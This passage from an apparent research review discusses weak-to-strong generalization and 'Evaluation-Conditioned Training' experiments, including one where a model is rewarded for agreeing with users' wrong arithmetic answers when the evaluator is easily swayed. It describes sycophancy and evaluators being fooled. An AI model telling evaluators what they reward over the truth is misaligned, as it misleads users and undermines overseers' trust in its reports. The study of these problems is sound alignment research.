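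This explanation limits what the experiments imply about human labels. The students had no earlier reason to model small classifiers, whereas language models train on a great deal of human writing and may predict human mistakes very well. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their results look better than they would be with people. The language tasks may also have been easy because the students had probably seen similar questions, with good answers, in their original training data. This objection applies less to the image test, because its students had learned from pictures without labels.

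Still, the study separates F from something very like B, the supervisor's own answer. Its results don't always show why a student gave a different answer. On a yes-or-no question, a student that doesn't repeat the supervisor's mistake is right, whether it knew the answer or just hadn't learned an irregular error.

A student model that has learned to copy its labels may also still represent the facts internally. On a group of language tasks, a probe trained with correct answers on the original large model's final layer was 72% accurate, while training the whole model on correct answers gave 82% accuracy. When the model was first trained on the weak labels, a probe then fitted with correct answers was 78% accurate. Training on imperfect labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, although a developer without correct answers would still have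 to find that information.

Burns and colleagues tested a chess version of the plan to label only easy scenes by training models on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hard ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. They had no supervisor's mistakes to copy, so a student can fail to use what it knows for reasons other than imitation. On the language tasks, however, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

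Later theoretical work supports the view that weak labels can do harm if training goes on too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the student's errors. It concludes that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right), and warns against fitting the weak labels too closely. For tasks that involve predicting a probability distribution, it proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree.

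### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports two small experiments on its proposal to tell a model what kind of evaluator is judging it.

In the first experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on slanted political articles, each with a label such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative", and then asked for articles under a new label, "unbiased". A grading model judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. Before this training, the model scored 82.0%, though it also refused more often. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the drop seen without them. The grader came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training articles, which could have affected the scores. This experiment has no equivalent of F, because even-handedness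 is a matter of style and balance.

The second experiment does involve a question of fact. A user answers a one-digit addition problem, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B, has to say whether the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model earns 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing with the user, where s measures how easily the evaluator is swayed. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and was given in the prompt as a percentage. In the final test, the prompt gave 0%, a value that had never appeared in training.

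| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| With shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| With correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The user gave a wrong answer on about half the problems, and the first column seems to be a share of all problems. If so, the untrained model accepted nearly every wrong answer, while the model trained with correct labels accepted fewer than half of them on average. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user.

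The size of the rewards explains part of the result. The average value of s was 1, so a model without access to the label received the same average reward for accepting a wrong answer as for rejecting it. Training without labels therefore did not push the model to stop agreeing. A model with access to the label received more reward for rejecting a wrong answer whenever s was below 1, as it was in about half of the training examples.

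This experiment separates F from what an easily swayed evaluator would reward. But truthful answers already received higher reward under the stricter evaluators in training, so the 0% label only required the model to continue a pattern it had been rewarded for. The hard cases in the SmartVault are those in which every evaluator available for training would be fooled. A test of such cases would have to keep s above 1 throughout training, so that agreeing with a wrong answer always received more reward than correcting it.
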